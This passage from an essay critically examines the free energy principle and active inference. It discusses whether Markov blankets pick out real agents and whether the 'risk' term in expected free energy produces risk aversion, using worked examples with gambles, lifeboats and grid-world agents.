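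They also acknowledge the tautology, saying that their mathematics formalises the truism that "on average, systems will do what it is that they do on average". In their view, trying to falsify the principle would be like trying to falsify calculus, because only the specific models that people derive from it can be wrong. When someone models a real system, they say, the specific model chosen does "most of the heavy lifting".

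The comparison with calculus is fair, but if a model's failure never counts against the principle, supporters can't cite a model's success as evidence for it. Physicists keep calculus because they could hardly work without it, but Byrnes doubts that neuroscientists need the free energy principle in the same way.

Ramstead and colleagues also claim that the principle provides the best possible model of a system, given what the modeller knows. They argue that it is mathematically equivalent to maximum entropy inference, which chooses the highest-entropy distribution that fits the known facts and so adds no unsupported assumptions. Suppose a modeller knows that a badger spends 80% of its time in its sett and the rest in four other places. The method gives each of the four a probability of 5%. If one of them is a road, it gets 5% whether it is busy or disused. This may be the best guess for someone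 who knows so little, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether the badger should cross.

Michael Kirchhoff argues in his 2025 book *The Idealized Mind* that describing the brain as an inference machine idealises it. In a comment on the book, *The Physics of ‘As If’*, Friston denies that the free energy principle simplifies brains in this way. He uses "as if" to mean a mathematical equivalence that people can interpret in several ways. An astronomer can treat the moon as a sphere and, in Friston's view, describe its motion exactly, although anyone who wants to land there needs to know about the craters. He says that describing the activity of large groups of neurons as inference is likewise exact.

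Robertson, Kiverstein and Kirchhoff defend a more realist position, arguing that some models based on the principle accurately describe the things they model. But even if it is exactly right to describe a brain as reducing surprise, it doesn't follow that the brain's owner wants to reduce surprise. Friston's example counts against him here, because someone asking what a particular agent should do is in the position of the person trying to land.

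### From lasting to wanting to last

Some supporters describe the theory as prescriptive. *Design, Cups, and Blankets. A Free-Energy-Principle-Based Approach to Product Design* (2026) calls active inference "a normative framework", with claims about the form that adaptive behaviour "must take". But "must" can state a condition without giving advice. For example, a bridge must bear its load to stand, but an engineer who knows this may still have good reasons to demolish it.

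Suppose a shipyard launched a hundred boats in the same year, and thirty are still afloat eighty years later. Nearly all of the thirty stayed in port during storms. We could truthfully say that boats that last look as if they avoid storms. But if one of the thirty is a lifeboat, that doesn't mean the lifeboat wants to last, or that its crew should stay in port when a ship is sinking offshore.

We can conclude that the crew should stay in port only if we assume that the boat's survival is the goal. The free energy principle doesn't supply that assumption, because it describes things that last whether or not they have goals. It also applies at several levels at once. A worker honeybee that stings a bear to defend its hive usually dies, and the principle describes both the bee and the colony without indicating whose survival should come first. Ramstead and colleagues also treat a thing's environment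 as an agent, which infers how best to dissipate the energy held in organised structures. The cold air around a wren on a winter night would then be as much an agent as the wren. If a thing had a reason to reduce surprise just because it can be described as doing so, the air would have as good a reason to freeze the wren as the wren has to stay warm.

In active inference, the preference distribution specifies the goal. Suppose the lifeboat has a 0.05 chance of sinking and a 0.9 chance of saving the sailors if it goes out. If it stays in port, it is safe but the sailors drown. The table gives the divergence of the predicted outcomes from the preferred ones for two crews.

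| What the crew prefers | Go out | Stay in port |
|---|---|---|
| Boat intact 0.999, boat lost 0.001 | 0.148 | 0.001 |
| Sailors saved 0.95, sailors drowned 0.05 | 0.021 | 2.996 |

With no ambiguity in either plan, the first crew stays in port and the second goes out, even though the storm, the forecast and the formula are the same for both. They choose differently because their preferences differ, and the principle gives no reason to favour either crew's preferences.

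A second premise is that hazards are improbable under the model that guides the boat. The argument from persistence shows only that a system's usual states are probable, and gales are as usual for a lifeboat as winter storms are for a trawlerman. The boat's record also gives no reason to rate one state it has never been in as more probable than another. It has never hit the reef to the north or visited the quiet bay to the south, so the crew needs a chart to tell them apart.

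The crew would also need actions that make the hazard less likely. The principle is some help here, since the average active states of a system in a steady state tend to lower its surprise. But this holds only while the conditions that sustain the steady state last. Moths flew safely at night for millions of years before people introduced lamps, and the same habits now lead many of them to circle a bulb until they die.

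Even if we grant that the boat's survival is the goal, the crew cannot use the principle to choose between two courses. Every boat still afloat has kept to its usual states simply because it is still afloat, and the same was true of every lost boat until it sank. Active inference is more useful because a crew can follow it well or badly, for example by misjudging the chance of sinking. But the crew can use it to choose a course only after deciding how much risk to the boat they will accept to save the sailors.

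## Whether Markov blankets mark out real agents

We can't say that an agent avoids surprise without first specifying its boundary, because surprise depends on whose usual states and sensations count. When a hermit crab outgrows its shell, for example, it climbs out and hurries unprotected to a larger one. This move is a rare but normal part of the crab's life, but if the agent is the crab together with its shell, that agent ceases to exist when the crab leaves.

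In the free energy principle, a Markov blanket is the set of states that separates a thing's inside from its outside. If blankets are real boundaries, we might be able to use the principle to identify which things have surprise to reduce. But if they depend on how a scientist chose to describe the situation, which things count as having surprise to reduce depends on that choice too.

### Boundaries in a model and boundaries in the world

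In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues argue that researchers use the term "Markov blanket" for two different things. One, which they call a Pearl blanket after Judea Pearl, is a feature of a statistical model that scientists can use to identify which variables they can ignore when estimating another. The other, a Friston blanket, is supposed to be a boundary in the world, such as the one between an organism and its surroundings. They accept the use of Pearl blankets, but object when someone works out a Pearl blanket and then claims to have found a Friston blanket.

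Their example is the knee-jerk reflex. A doctor taps a patient below the knee with a hammer, neurons in the spine respond, and the leg kicks. The patient can also move the leg on purpose, when the cortex sends a command to the same spinal neurons, and a stranger could move it by kicking it. The table applies the usual rule for a Markov blanket (parents, children and co-parents) to three versions of the story.

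| Model | Chosen as "inside" | Resulting blanket |
|---|---|---|
| Hammer acts directly on spinal neurons | Command from the cortex | Patient's intention, spinal neurons, hammer |
| Hammer acts directly on spinal neurons | Spinal neurons | Command from the cortex, hammer, leg movement, stranger's kick |
| Hammer stretches a muscle, which acts on spinal neurons | Command from the cortex | Patient's intention, spinal neurons, muscle stretch |

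All three blankets are correct, but none of them coincides with the patient's skin. In the first, the doctor's hammer is part of the boundary around the patient's motor command. In the second, the patient's brain is a source of input to the "agent", just as the hammer is. Adding one variable removes the hammer from the first blanket, and a modeller could keep adding tendons, nerve fibres and ions with no natural place to stop. A modeller can identify a blanket only after choosing the variables and deciding which of them are inside.

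Bruineberg and colleagues find similar choices in the simulation that Friston used in 2013 to show blankets forming by themselves. Particles in a "primordial soup" moved under Newtonian and electrochemical forces. Friston recorded which particles affected which others electrochemically, took the eight most densely connected as the internal states, and traced their blanket. In the picture, the blanket looks like a cell membrane. But he left the Newtonian forces out of the record without explaining why. And because the simulation's forces act only at short range, the particles surrounding a dense cluster were always likely to form its blanket.

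Agents may still have real boundaries, just as a coast exists even though its measured length depends on the scale of the map. Andy Clark takes roughly this view. He treats a blanket in a model as a sign that some boundary in the world produces the independence, but allows that such boundaries can shift and that a thing may have several at once. Finding the same blanket under many reasonable choices of variables would be good evidence of a real boundary. But that evidence would come from the agreement between models, and the hermit crab might still have two boundaries supported in this way.

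### Gaps in the original derivation

Even after a modeller has chosen the variables, the blanket may not be where the theory predicts. Friston's 2013 argument required the inside and outside to influence each other only through the blanket. Later versions require them to be statistically independent once the blanket states are known. *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2020) proves that neither condition implies the other.

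Two things that interact only through a boundary can stay correlated even when the state of the boundary is known. Suppose two prisoners in adjoining cells communicate through a hatch that holds one note at a time. A guard who reads the note now in the hatch can still learn about one prisoner's plans by questioning the other, because earlier notes influenced them both. In one example from Biehl and his co-authors, with a single variable for each kind of state, the inside and outside don't directly influence each other but still have a correlation of about 0.15 given the sensory and active states.

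Friston next claimed that internal states encode a belief about the outside, and that internal and active states change so as to lower its free energy. Biehl and colleagues describe systems in which no such belief exists. They also find a mistake in the argument for the cases where one does. Friston reasoned that the divergence between the belief and the exact posterior must have zero slope, and concluded that the two must be equal. But a slope of zero everywhere implies only that the divergence stays constant as the internal and active states vary. In Biehl and colleagues' counterexample, the divergence can be arbitrarily large, so the encoded belief could be very wrong about the outside.

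Newer versions of the theory avoid this by attaching the belief to the most likely internal state for each state of the blanket, as in the thermostat example. Biehl and colleagues accept that this is a different proposal and that their counterexamples don't apply to it, but they doubt its interpretation. The thermostat's average voltage depends only on the state of the blanket, so it can't contain more information about the room than the blanket does. It is also unclear why the belief should belong to the circuit and not to the probe.

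They limit their critique to the attempt to show that agents that minimise expected free energy must appear wherever there is a Markov blanket. The critique does not apply to models that assume such an agent from the start.

### How few simple systems qualify

Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, asked which systems satisfy the theory's conditions. They studied linear systems, where each state's influence is proportional to its value, and assumed that the influences between parts were weak. They reasoned that conditions that fail in these systems are unlikely to hold in more complex ones.

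With one variable of each kind and equal noise in all of them, their result for the blanket condition comes to this. Once the blanket states are fixed, the correlation between inside and outside is approximately

(c₁c₂ + c₃c₄) / 4

where c₁ and c₂ are the strengths with which the sensory state affects the outside and the inside, and c₃ and c₄ are the same for the active state. If all four are 0.1, the remaining correlation is 0.005. It disappears only if the products are zero or happen to cancel. So the trouble comes from blanket states that push in both directions, like the notes in the hatch. An animal's working muscles, for example, warm both its core and the air around it.

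The problem doesn't arise for a thermostat, at least while its influences are weak. The probe barely warms the room, and the heater doesn't act directly on the voltage in the circuit, so both products are zero. Aguilera and colleagues count one-way loops of this kind among the exceptions.

But the thermostat fails the next condition, which concerns circulation. This is the part of a system's motion that carries it along lines of equal surprise. In the version of the theory they examined, circulation must not link the outside, the sensory states, the active states and the inside to one another. For weak influences, this requires any two of these groups to affect each other equally strongly, and it rules out any direct effect of active states on the outside. The probe would have to warm the room as much as the room warms the probe, and the heater could heat the room only through the probe.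 Biehl and colleagues start from slightly different assumptions and also get a chain in which the sensory states have no direct effect on the inside.

Aguilera and his co-authors conclude that the conditions hold only in "a very narrow space of parameters". Living things are unlikely to meet them, since they depend on asymmetric exchanges with their surroundings, such as taking in food and giving off heat.

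They raise a further problem for the systems that do qualify. The derivation describes a system's average motion over all the occasions when its blanket is in a given state, which is not the same as how the most likely state moves as the blanket changes. In their simulations, even very small amounts of noise make the two differ. They compare the derivation to saying that the animals in a population act, on average, to maximise the number of genes they pass on. This might be true and yet tell us little about one animal, whose behaviour depends on its own history. Questions about risk are usually about the one animal. Goats may on average move away from cliff edges, but we can't infer from this that a particular goat that has just slipped will step back.

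### Repairs, and the price of an approximate blanket

Defenders have mostly accepted the algebra. Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, calls the derivations "largely correct" on the two points he discusses, but denies that they are fatal to the principle. He grants that the version based on states is the wrong tool for some simple systems, and conjectures that the version based on whole paths will restore the principle's explanatory power. The prisoner example suggests why it might, since a guard who had read every note in order would have far less to gain from questioning the prisoners.

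Friston and others had meanwhile added conditions to the version based on states. Heins and Da Costa (2022) analyse these conditions in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*. Circulation may now link the outside with the sensory states, and the inside with the active states, but it may not cross between these two pairs. This is an improvement because it allows a heater to act directly on a room. The conditions still don't guarantee a blanket, which requires the product of two tables of numbers to be zero. One table gives the circulation between external and sensory states, and the other gives the statistical dependence between sensory and internal states.

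Heins and Da Costa argue that this becomes likely in large systems whose parts interact only with their neighbours, since both tables then consist mostly of zeros. Suppose each external state circulates with three randomly chosen sensory states, and each internal state depends on three, also chosen at random. With ten sensory states, a given external state and a given internal state have none in common 29% of the time. With a thousand, this rises to 99%.

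That isn't decisive, because a thousand external and a thousand internal states make a million pairs, and about 9,000 of them would still share a sensory state. Random placement is too pessimistic an assumption, though, for a body that keeps its inside well away from its outside. Heins and Da Costa leave it to future work to find out whether realistic models meet their conditions.

*One person's modus ponens* (2022) makes the bolder version of this reply. Raja and colleagues had argued that some interesting systems have no Markov blanket, so the free energy principle doesn't cover them. The paper cites work in which the probability of finding a blanket approaches 1 as the number of dimensions grows. But these blankets are "soft", meaning they let some influence through. A "blanket index" measures how far a system is from having a perfect blanket, which scores zero.

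A blanket that leaks a little may be good enough for many purposes, and no real membrane is perfect. But small leaks can add up. Fifty uncorrelated internal variables, each with a remaining correlation of only 0.1 with some external variable, can together account for half of its remaining variation. The results about beliefs also assume exact independence, so anyone who relies on a leaky blanket has to show separately that a small leak causes only a small error.

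The most awkward problem is that someone must decide how much leakage is too much. Suppose the hermit crab alone has a leakage index of 0.04, the crab with its shell 0.02, and the crab with its shell and the anemone riding on it 0.03. A cut-off of 0.05 gives three overlapping agents, while a cut-off of 0.025 leaves only the crab with its shell, an agent that ceases to exist whenever the crab changes shells. Choosing the system with the lowest index would remove the need for a cut-off, but it isn't obvious why the system that leaks least should be the one whose surprise matters.

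### Growth, metabolism and movement

Biologists and philosophers have a different objection, which would hold even if the mathematics were correct. In *Laying down a forking path*, Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer (2022) defend the enactive approach, in which living things make and remake themselves by interacting with the world. This approach grew out of the theory of autopoiesis, or self-production. An autopoietic system is a network of chemical processes that regenerates itself and so separates itself from its surroundings.

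A cell builds its own membrane and continually replaces the molecules in it, whereas a thermostat does nothing to make or maintain its factory-built boundary. Both may have a Markov blanket, because a blanket requires only that certain variables be independent, whatever made them so. Supporters of the free energy principle have often treated blankets as equivalent to the boundaries that living things produce, or claimed that the principle absorbs the theory of autopoiesis. Di Paolo and colleagues reply that these supporters have overlooked the definition of autopoiesis.

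Their deeper objection is that a steady state assumes a fixed set of variables, whereas living things change the set. When a tadpole becomes a frog, it loses its gills and tail and gains lungs and legs, so the movement of water over its gills, once an important sensory state, no longer exists. Di Paolo and his co-authors say that organisms also alter the constraints and even the dynamical laws that govern them, in ways that depend on their history. The version based on paths only partly answers this objection, since it drops the steady state but still needs the flow of the system's states to follow the same rules throughout the period of interest. A modeller can choose a period short enough to exclude metamorphosis, but the model then leaves out a change the animal has to survive.

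Di Paolo and his co-authors don't offer a proof that the free energy principle can never accommodate growth and development, and they don't object to particular models that use it to make sense of data.

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, has argued in a post that movement causes trouble too. He concludes that agent boundaries are not Markov blankets unless the blankets are understood non-causally. In a model with one variable for each square metre of a field, a blanket is a fixed set of those variables. If a fox always walked the same route, a modeller could pick out the squares around it at each moment. But a real fox turns left when it hears a vole on the left, so which squares surround it depends on what happens, and no set chosen in advance will contain the fox and nothing else.

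A modeller who isn't tied to the causal diagram could define a new variable, "whatever is touching the fox's skin, wherever the fox is". This might well give a blanket, but to define the variable, the modeller must already know what counts as the fox.

### Blankets that move

Beck and Ramstead try to solve this problem in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025). They note that the usual counterexamples, such as flames and organisms, have moving boundaries, and they attribute many of the criticisms to an earlier focus on "static" blankets. Their algorithm takes recordings of many small elements and labels each one as inside an object, on its boundary or in its surroundings. The labels can change from moment to moment, so an object can travel or exchange matter with its environment and still count as the same object.

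They tested it on simple numerical examples: a Newton's cradle (the desk toy with a row of swinging steel balls), a burning fuse, the Lorenz attractor and a simulated cell. The algorithm labelled the parts sensibly in each. This answers the fox problem better than adding a variable that mentions the fox, because the algorithm has to find the object in the data. The tests are modest, though. Somebody still has to choose what to record, which caused the trouble with the knee, and a growing tadpole would be a harder case than a fuse because the rules it follows change along with its boundary.

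### What a blanket adds to the question of risk

The burning fuse is a useful success because nobody would think a fuse wants to last. Its burning region moves along the cord, turning unburnt material into ash, until the cord runs out and the fire goes out. It never slows down to save fuel. If a moving blanket surrounds the burning region, then a thing can have a blanket and still bring about its own end.

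Markov blankets also fail to pick out agents among things that last. Bruineberg and colleagues cite a worked example in which a steam engine with a Watt governor, a pair of spinning weights that steadies its speed, qualifies as performing active inference. The researchers who worked out the example asked what anyone gains by describing the engine this way. A stone also has a Markov blanket and keeps its shape for millions of years, but it does nothing to protect itself from the frost that will eventually split it.

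W. Ross Ashby, who helped prove the good regulator theorem, described in 1962 how easily such survivors appear. If we split any large system that has settled down into two parts, he wrote, and call one "organism" and the other "environment", the organism will seem peculiarly able to survive whatever the environment does to it. Di Paolo and colleagues see a resemblance to Friston's argument, and complain that both leave it unclear whether the boundary is real or drawn only by the observer.

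A blanket is useful once there is some other reason to think that a thing is an agent. It defines which signals count as the agent's observations and which changes count as its actions, and nobody could calculate the agent's surprise without these. The boundary is easy to draw for a robot that runs an active inference program, because the designer has listed its sensors and motors. Drawing one for an animal is harder but still worth attempting, and an approximate boundary is often enough.

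A Markov blanket also shows where a hazard enters. Carbon monoxide reaches the blood through the lungs, just as oxygen does, so a blanket around the body would include the surface that both gases cross, but it wouldn't show which one is poisonous.

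## Whether "risk" in active inference means risk aversion

An active inference agent minimises a quantity called risk, but whether it avoids risk in the ordinary sense depends on its preferences. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, write that minimising this quantity, which is part of expected free energy, "leads to risk averse decisions". But the agent takes a sure £50 over a coin toss for £100 or nothing, as a risk-averse person would, only if its preferences make it do so, and with the simplest preferences it takes the coin toss.

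### What lowers the risk term

Risk, the divergence of the predicted outcomes q(o) from the preferred ones c(o), splits into two parts:

D( q ‖ c ) = −E[ ln c(o) ] − H(q)

where H(q) is the entropy of the predicted outcomes. Suppose a designer builds the preferences from a utility u(o), so that ln c(o) = k × u(o) − ln Z. Here k sets how strongly the agent cares about utility, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Then

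D( q ‖ c ) = −k × E[ u(o) ] − H(q) + ln Z

The last term is the same for every plan. A plan can therefore have low risk because its expected utility is high or because its outcomes are spread out, which means that unpredictability counts in its favour.

Suppose the only outcomes are £0, £50 and £100, and the log preference rises by 0.02 with each pound. The preferred probabilities are then 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665. A sure £50 has a risk of 1.408 nats. A fair gamble between £0 and £100 has the same average payout, but its entropy of 0.693 nats lowers its risk to 0.714 nats.

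This agent values every extra pound equally, so if it maximised expected utility, it would be indifferent between a sure £50 and a 50% chance of £100. Instead, it prefers the gamble whenever the chance of £100 is above about 23%, even though a gamble near that threshold pays only about £23 on average.

Economists usually call a gamble risky when its payouts are far apart, but entropy depends only on the probabilities. A coin toss for £49 or £51 gets the same entropy bonus of 0.693 nats as a toss for £0 or £100, if the model lists the amounts as separate outcomes. A sure £50 that arrives in a red or a blue envelope at random also gets this bonus, if the model distinguishes the envelopes. The random colour makes the plan more attractive even though the agent has no preference between the colours.

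Da Costa and his co-authors describe the entropy term as a way of keeping options open. This is reasonable when the agent will later choose among the possible states. But the entropy term counts just as much when chance will decide the outcome, as when someone has bet on a coin toss and has no options while the coin is in the air.

The bonus also depends on how the designer models the gamble. So far, the state of the world has included the result of the toss, which the payout reveals. If the state is instead only "holding a ticket", and the payout varies at random given that state, the plan has an ambiguity of 0.693 nats. For preferences over observations, this brings the gamble's total to 1.408, which ties with the sure £50. The totals differ because expected free energy subtracts information gain. The agent learns how the coin landed from the payout in the first model, but has nothing to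 learn in the second. A gambler would see no difference between the two models, and the information is worthless to the agent in either case.

### Where aversion comes from

If the preferences change to 0.001 for £0, 0.5 for £50 and 0.499 for £100, the sure £50 has a risk of 0.693 nats and the gamble has a risk of 3.108, so the agent takes the sure money. The formula is the same, but the first £50 now raises the log preference by 6.2 and the second barely changes it, so the agent has far more to lose than to gain by gambling.

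Economists explain most risk aversion in the same way. Utility that rises more slowly as wealth grows is concave, and anyone who maximises the average of a concave utility will prefer a sure amount to a gamble with the same mean. Active inference can copy this through the preference distribution, but the copy has to overcome the entropy bonus. The agent prefers the sure £50 to the fair gamble only if

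c(£50) > 2 × √( c(£0) × c(£100) )

Mild risk aversion in the preferences isn't enough to make an active inference agent refuse a gamble. Suppose the choice is between a sure £50 and an even chance of £100 or nothing, and the log preferences, leaving out the constant, are 0 for nothing, 1.2 for £50 and 2 for £100. An expected utility maximiser takes the sure £50, because 1.2 is more than the gamble's average of 1. The active inference agent adds the gamble's entropy, 0.693, to that average and takes the gamble, because 1.693 is more than 1.2. A designer who uses a mildly risk-averse person's utilities as log preferences may therefore build an agent that gambles when that person wouldn't.

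### Turning down a sure £100

Under the first preferences, £100 is the best outcome. A sure £100 has a risk of 0.408 nats. A lottery that pays nothing with probability 0.090, £50 with probability 0.245 and £100 with probability 0.665 matches the preferences exactly, so its risk is zero. The agent chooses the lottery, even though it never pays more than £100 and pays less about a third of the time.

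No expected utility maximiser would do this. The expected utility of a lottery is an average of the utilities of its prizes, so it can't exceed the utility of the best prize. An expected utility maximiser that prefers £100 to each of the other two amounts therefore can't prefer this lottery to £100, whatever utilities it assigns to the three amounts.

Matching a distribution is sometimes sensible. A warden who guards three gates against poachers may want to visit them in fixed proportions but in an unpredictable order, and always visiting the most important one would be a bad plan. An agent, however, has no use for variety in its payouts. Its preference of 0.090 for £0 was meant only to mark £0 as the worst outcome, but minimising the divergence makes it a target for how often £0 should occur.

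Raising k fixes this by sharpening the preferences. If the log preference rises by 0.04 per pound instead of 0.02, the sure £100 just beats that lottery. At 0.2 per pound, the lottery has a risk of 3.416 nats and the sure £100 has a risk of 0.00005 nats. The entropy bonus for a fair coin toss is 0.693 nats whatever the value of k, but it is worth about £35 at 0.02 nats per pound, £3.50 at 0.2 and 35p at 2.

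Da Costa and colleagues prove that as k grows without bound, the preference distribution puts all its weight on the outcomes with the highest reward, and a plan that minimises expected free energy also maximises expected reward. The result holds even when the agent can't fully observe the state, provided that it knows how the world works and its inference is exact. Among plans with equal expected reward, the agent picks the one for which uncertainty about future states, minus ambiguity, is greatest.

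The resulting agent is risk-neutral, but it chooses the gamble when expected rewards are equal. However sharp the first preferences become, it prefers the coin toss to a sure £50, because the two have the same expected reward and differ only in entropy. It would choose a sure £51 once those preferences were sharp enough. Risk aversion has to come from the reward. If a second £50 brings less reward than the first, an agent with sharp enough preferences avoids the gamble.

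Whether an agent maximises reward in the limit also depends on how it plans. The standard scheme, which scores fixed sequences of actions, does so only when the agent looks one step ahead, while sophisticated inference does so over any finite number of steps.

### Whether active inference contains expected utility theory

Supporters often present expected utility as a special case of active inference. Sajid, Da Costa and colleagues (2021) do this in *Active inference, Bayesian optimal design, and expected utility* by removing terms from expected free energy. Removing the information gain leaves the negative of expected utility, and removing the preferences leaves a criterion for designing informative experiments. They describe active inference as combining the two, and report that an agent that maximises expected utility fails to use an informative cue in a T-shaped maze.

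In *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*, Kuhn (2025) disputes both the claim and the comparison. One arm of that maze holds a reward and the other an equal punishment. The agent has two moves and can't leave an arm once it has entered. Guessing is worth 0 on average, while visiting the cue first makes the reward certain. Kuhn's agent, like the rat that planned ahead, therefore visits the cue even with linear utility and no curiosity.

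In Da Costa and others' maze, where one arm paid $1,000 a step, the agent could leave the wrong arm. With $1,000 counted as 1, guessing gives a total of 0 or 2 with equal probability, while visiting the cue first gives 1, so a risk-neutral agent is indifferent between them. Kuhn points out that an agent with a concave utility function prefers the cue. If utility is the square root of the reward, guessing has an expected utility of 0.707 and visiting the cue has a utility of 1. Economists have used such functions since the eighteenth century, so he rejects the suggestion that an expected utility agent needs an improvised bonus to look at the cue.

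Kuhn also gives a case where active inference does worse by this standard. A paraglider can climb one of two mountains with a chasm between them. He has a 0.6 probability of reaching the top of the first, which is 1 km high, and a 0.4 probability of reaching the top of the second, which is 1.5 km high. If he fails, he ends up in the chasm, which counts as zero height. Both climbs have an average height of 0.6 km and the same entropy, 0.673 nats. If log preference rises by 1 with each kilometre, an active inference agent is indifferent between them, whereas a risk-averse climber chooses the first.

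The example favors active inference because the two entropies cancel. If we add a gentle hill 0.6 km high that the paraglider is certain to reach, all three plans have the same average height, but the active inference agent ranks the hill last. The agent would choose the hill only if the hill were more than 1.27 km high, which is taller than the first mountain. Otherwise, it accepts at least a 40% chance of falling into the chasm, a hazard in the ordinary sense, in return for height and unpredictability.

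A supporter could reply that the designer should have used other preferences. If log preference followed the square root of height, the agent would choose the first mountain over the second, as the cautious climber does. Kuhn considers this reply and says that the two theories agree only if utility is linear in reward or active inference allows each agent its own utility function. He doubts that the second option fits a theory presented as starting from physics. His doubt weakens the claim that the free energy principle explains what agents want, but it matters less for active inference as an engineering method, where the designer chooses the preferences anyway.

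Kuhn then tries to connect the theories through bounded rationality, which limits how much an agent can deliberate by capping the divergence between its distribution over outcomes after deliberation and the one it started with. Under this cap, the best distribution gives each outcome a probability proportional to its starting probability times an exponential of its utility. If the agent takes this as its preference distribution, its objective becomes the divergence that active inference calls risk.

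The connection is looser than it appears, because the starting probabilities depend on the action the agent is considering, and Kuhn has to assume that the resulting preferences don't depend on it. Under this assumption, the two objectives agree when the agent can see the state and differ by the ambiguity term when it can't. In the version of the £100 gamble where the payout is random given the state, the bounded agent scores 0.714 and gambles, while the active inference agent scores 1.408 and is indifferent.

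Expected utility is a limiting case of active inference, reached either by removing the entropy and information terms or by sharpening the preferences until those terms hardly matter. The agent's attitude to risk then comes entirely from its utility function, as it does in economics.

### Agents that assume good luck

Risk-sensitive control, a branch of engineering, changes the attitude to risk without changing the rewards. Its usual objective is

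( 1 / β ) × ln E[ exp( β × R ) ]

where R is the total reward. When β is small, this is roughly the average reward plus β/2 times its variance, as *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) sets out. A negative β makes the agent risk-averse and a positive one makes it risk-seeking.

*Risk-Sensitive Variational Actor-Critic* (Granados, Ebrahimi and Pacheco, 2025) illustrates this with a choice of three arms. The table gives each arm's payouts, its value under the formula, and its average payout plus entropy. An active inference agent would rank the arms by that sum if its log preference rose by 1 with each point.

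| Arm | Average | Risk-seeking, β = 1 | Risk-averse, β = −1 | Average plus entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 10, with a 10% chance of 10 | 1 | 7.698 | 0.105 | 1.325 |
| 0 or 4, equally likely | 2 | 3.325 | 0.675 | 2.693 |
| 1 for certain | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The risk-seeking agent takes the long shot, and the risk-averse agent takes the guaranteed point. The active inference agent makes the same choice as a risk-neutral agent, but it ranks the long shot above the guaranteed point, even though both average one point.

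In their synthesis of discrete active inference, Da Costa and colleagues say that minimising risk leads to "risk sensitive policies" in economics. This is safer than "risk averse" because risk-sensitive agents include those that seek risk. But a risk-seeking agent of the usual kind responds to the size of the stakes. With β at 0.02 per pound, a toss for £0 or £100 is worth 0.434 more than a sure £50 before dividing by β, and a toss for £49 or £51 is worth only 0.0002 more. Under active inference, the advantage is 0.693 for both tosses.

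The same paper links the risk term to Kullback-Leibler control. In this method, the agent chooses the probabilities of outcomes directly, with a penalty for how far it moves them from what would have happened without it. Suppose a gambler with the first preferences could bias the coin under this penalty. The best choice is to raise the chance of £100 from 0.5 to 0.881. After subtracting the penalty, the gamble is worth 1.434, compared with 1 for the sure £50. The risk-seeking formula also gives 1.434 for an ordinary fair coin, before dividing by β. *Particle Value Functions* (2017) notes that control with a Kullback-Leibler penalty is another view of risk-sensitive control, and compares the relation between them to that between variational inference and maximum likelihood.

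The coin also shows why some methods that treat control as inference accidentally make agents seek risk. These methods add an imaginary event, loosely "the agent acted optimally", whose probability rises exponentially with reward. The agent looks for behaviour that makes this event probable. But someone who learns that a gambler did well should also conclude that the coin probably landed in his favour. If the method lets the agent plan with that conclusion, the agent will act as though the chance of £100 were 0.881 instead of 0.5.

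Granados and colleagues describe this as an optimistic model of the world. Many methods prevent this optimism by forcing the agent to keep the true probabilities, but the resulting behaviour can be too random. Granados and colleagues instead let the model depart from the true probabilities in either direction. When β is negative, the model becomes pessimistic and exaggerates the chance of bad outcomes, so the agent behaves cautiously.

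An active inference agent that relies on its own forecast doesn't make the gambler's mistake. It believes the coin is fair and takes the bet anyway, because its preferred distribution is spread over several outcomes.

*Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (2018) deliberately uses a risk-seeking utility to make an agent explore when it is unsure how its environment works. A farmer who plants a strip of unfamiliar seed may lose that strip, but if the seed is good she can use it every year. Betting on the weather teaches her nothing she can use again. The information term in expected free energy can make the same distinction, provided that the model separates what the agent can usefully learn from luck. The model in the coin-toss gamble did not separate them, so the term included luck as if it were something learnt.

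### Changing the measure of divergence

Another proposal leaves the preferences alone and replaces the Kullback-Leibler divergence with a family of measures called Rényi divergences:

D_α( q ‖ p ) = ln( Σ q(x)^α × p(x)^(1−α) ) / ( α − 1 )

As α approaches 1, the Rényi divergence becomes the Kullback-Leibler divergence. *Bayesian brains and the Rényi divergence* (2021) uses the Rényi divergence in the bound that an agent minimises when it forms beliefs. Different values of α lead to different beliefs from the same evidence, and so to different choices. The paper offers this as an explanation of why some people are more risk-averse than others, one that doesn't require them to have different priors. In its simulations of choices among several options with uncertain payouts, agents with large α had more consistent preferences.

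Suppose the evidence suggests that a fruit machine probably pays about £5 a go but may be faulty and pay almost nothing. An agent whose belief must be a single bell curve can't represent both possibilities properly. It tends to settle on a narrow curve around one of them if α is high, and a wide curve covering both if α is low. If the narrow curve sits at £5, the high-α agent overlooks the possible fault and keeps playing, while the low-α agent may stop if it strongly dislikes poor payouts.

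This is a plausible source of differences between people, but it isn't risk aversion in the economist's sense. The two agents disagree about what the machine will pay. If both could represent the exact posterior, the divergence would be zero for any positive α and they would agree. Someone who refuses to bet £100 on a fair coin toss already knows the odds, so α can't explain the refusal. *Risk-sensitive control as inference with Rényi divergence* (2024) applies the same family of divergences to control, where the attitude to risk is part of the objective.

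### Soft goals, hard goals and unfamiliar routes

The entropy bonus also causes trouble in a world without randomness, because an agent's forecast can be spread out simply because the agent doesn't know how the world works. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) found this with simulated agents on a grid of nine tiles. The agents started in one corner and had four moves to reach the opposite one, so only 6 of the 256 possible sequences succeeded. The agents didn't know at first where each move would take them.

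The researchers compared hard goals, which put nearly all the preference on one tile, with soft goals, which spread it over several tiles according to their distance from the target. Some agents also had a separate goal for each step, marking out a route. Ten agents of each kind made 200 attempts.

Agents with hard goals for every step did best, and all ten succeeded on every attempt from the eighth onwards. Agents with soft goals for every step learnt more slowly and occasionally lapsed. Agents with only a final goal took longer still. Their success rate dropped sharply at around the fiftieth attempt, then recovered to at least 60% on most attempts. When planning, they sometimes gave sequences that miss the goal a higher probability than sequences that reach it.

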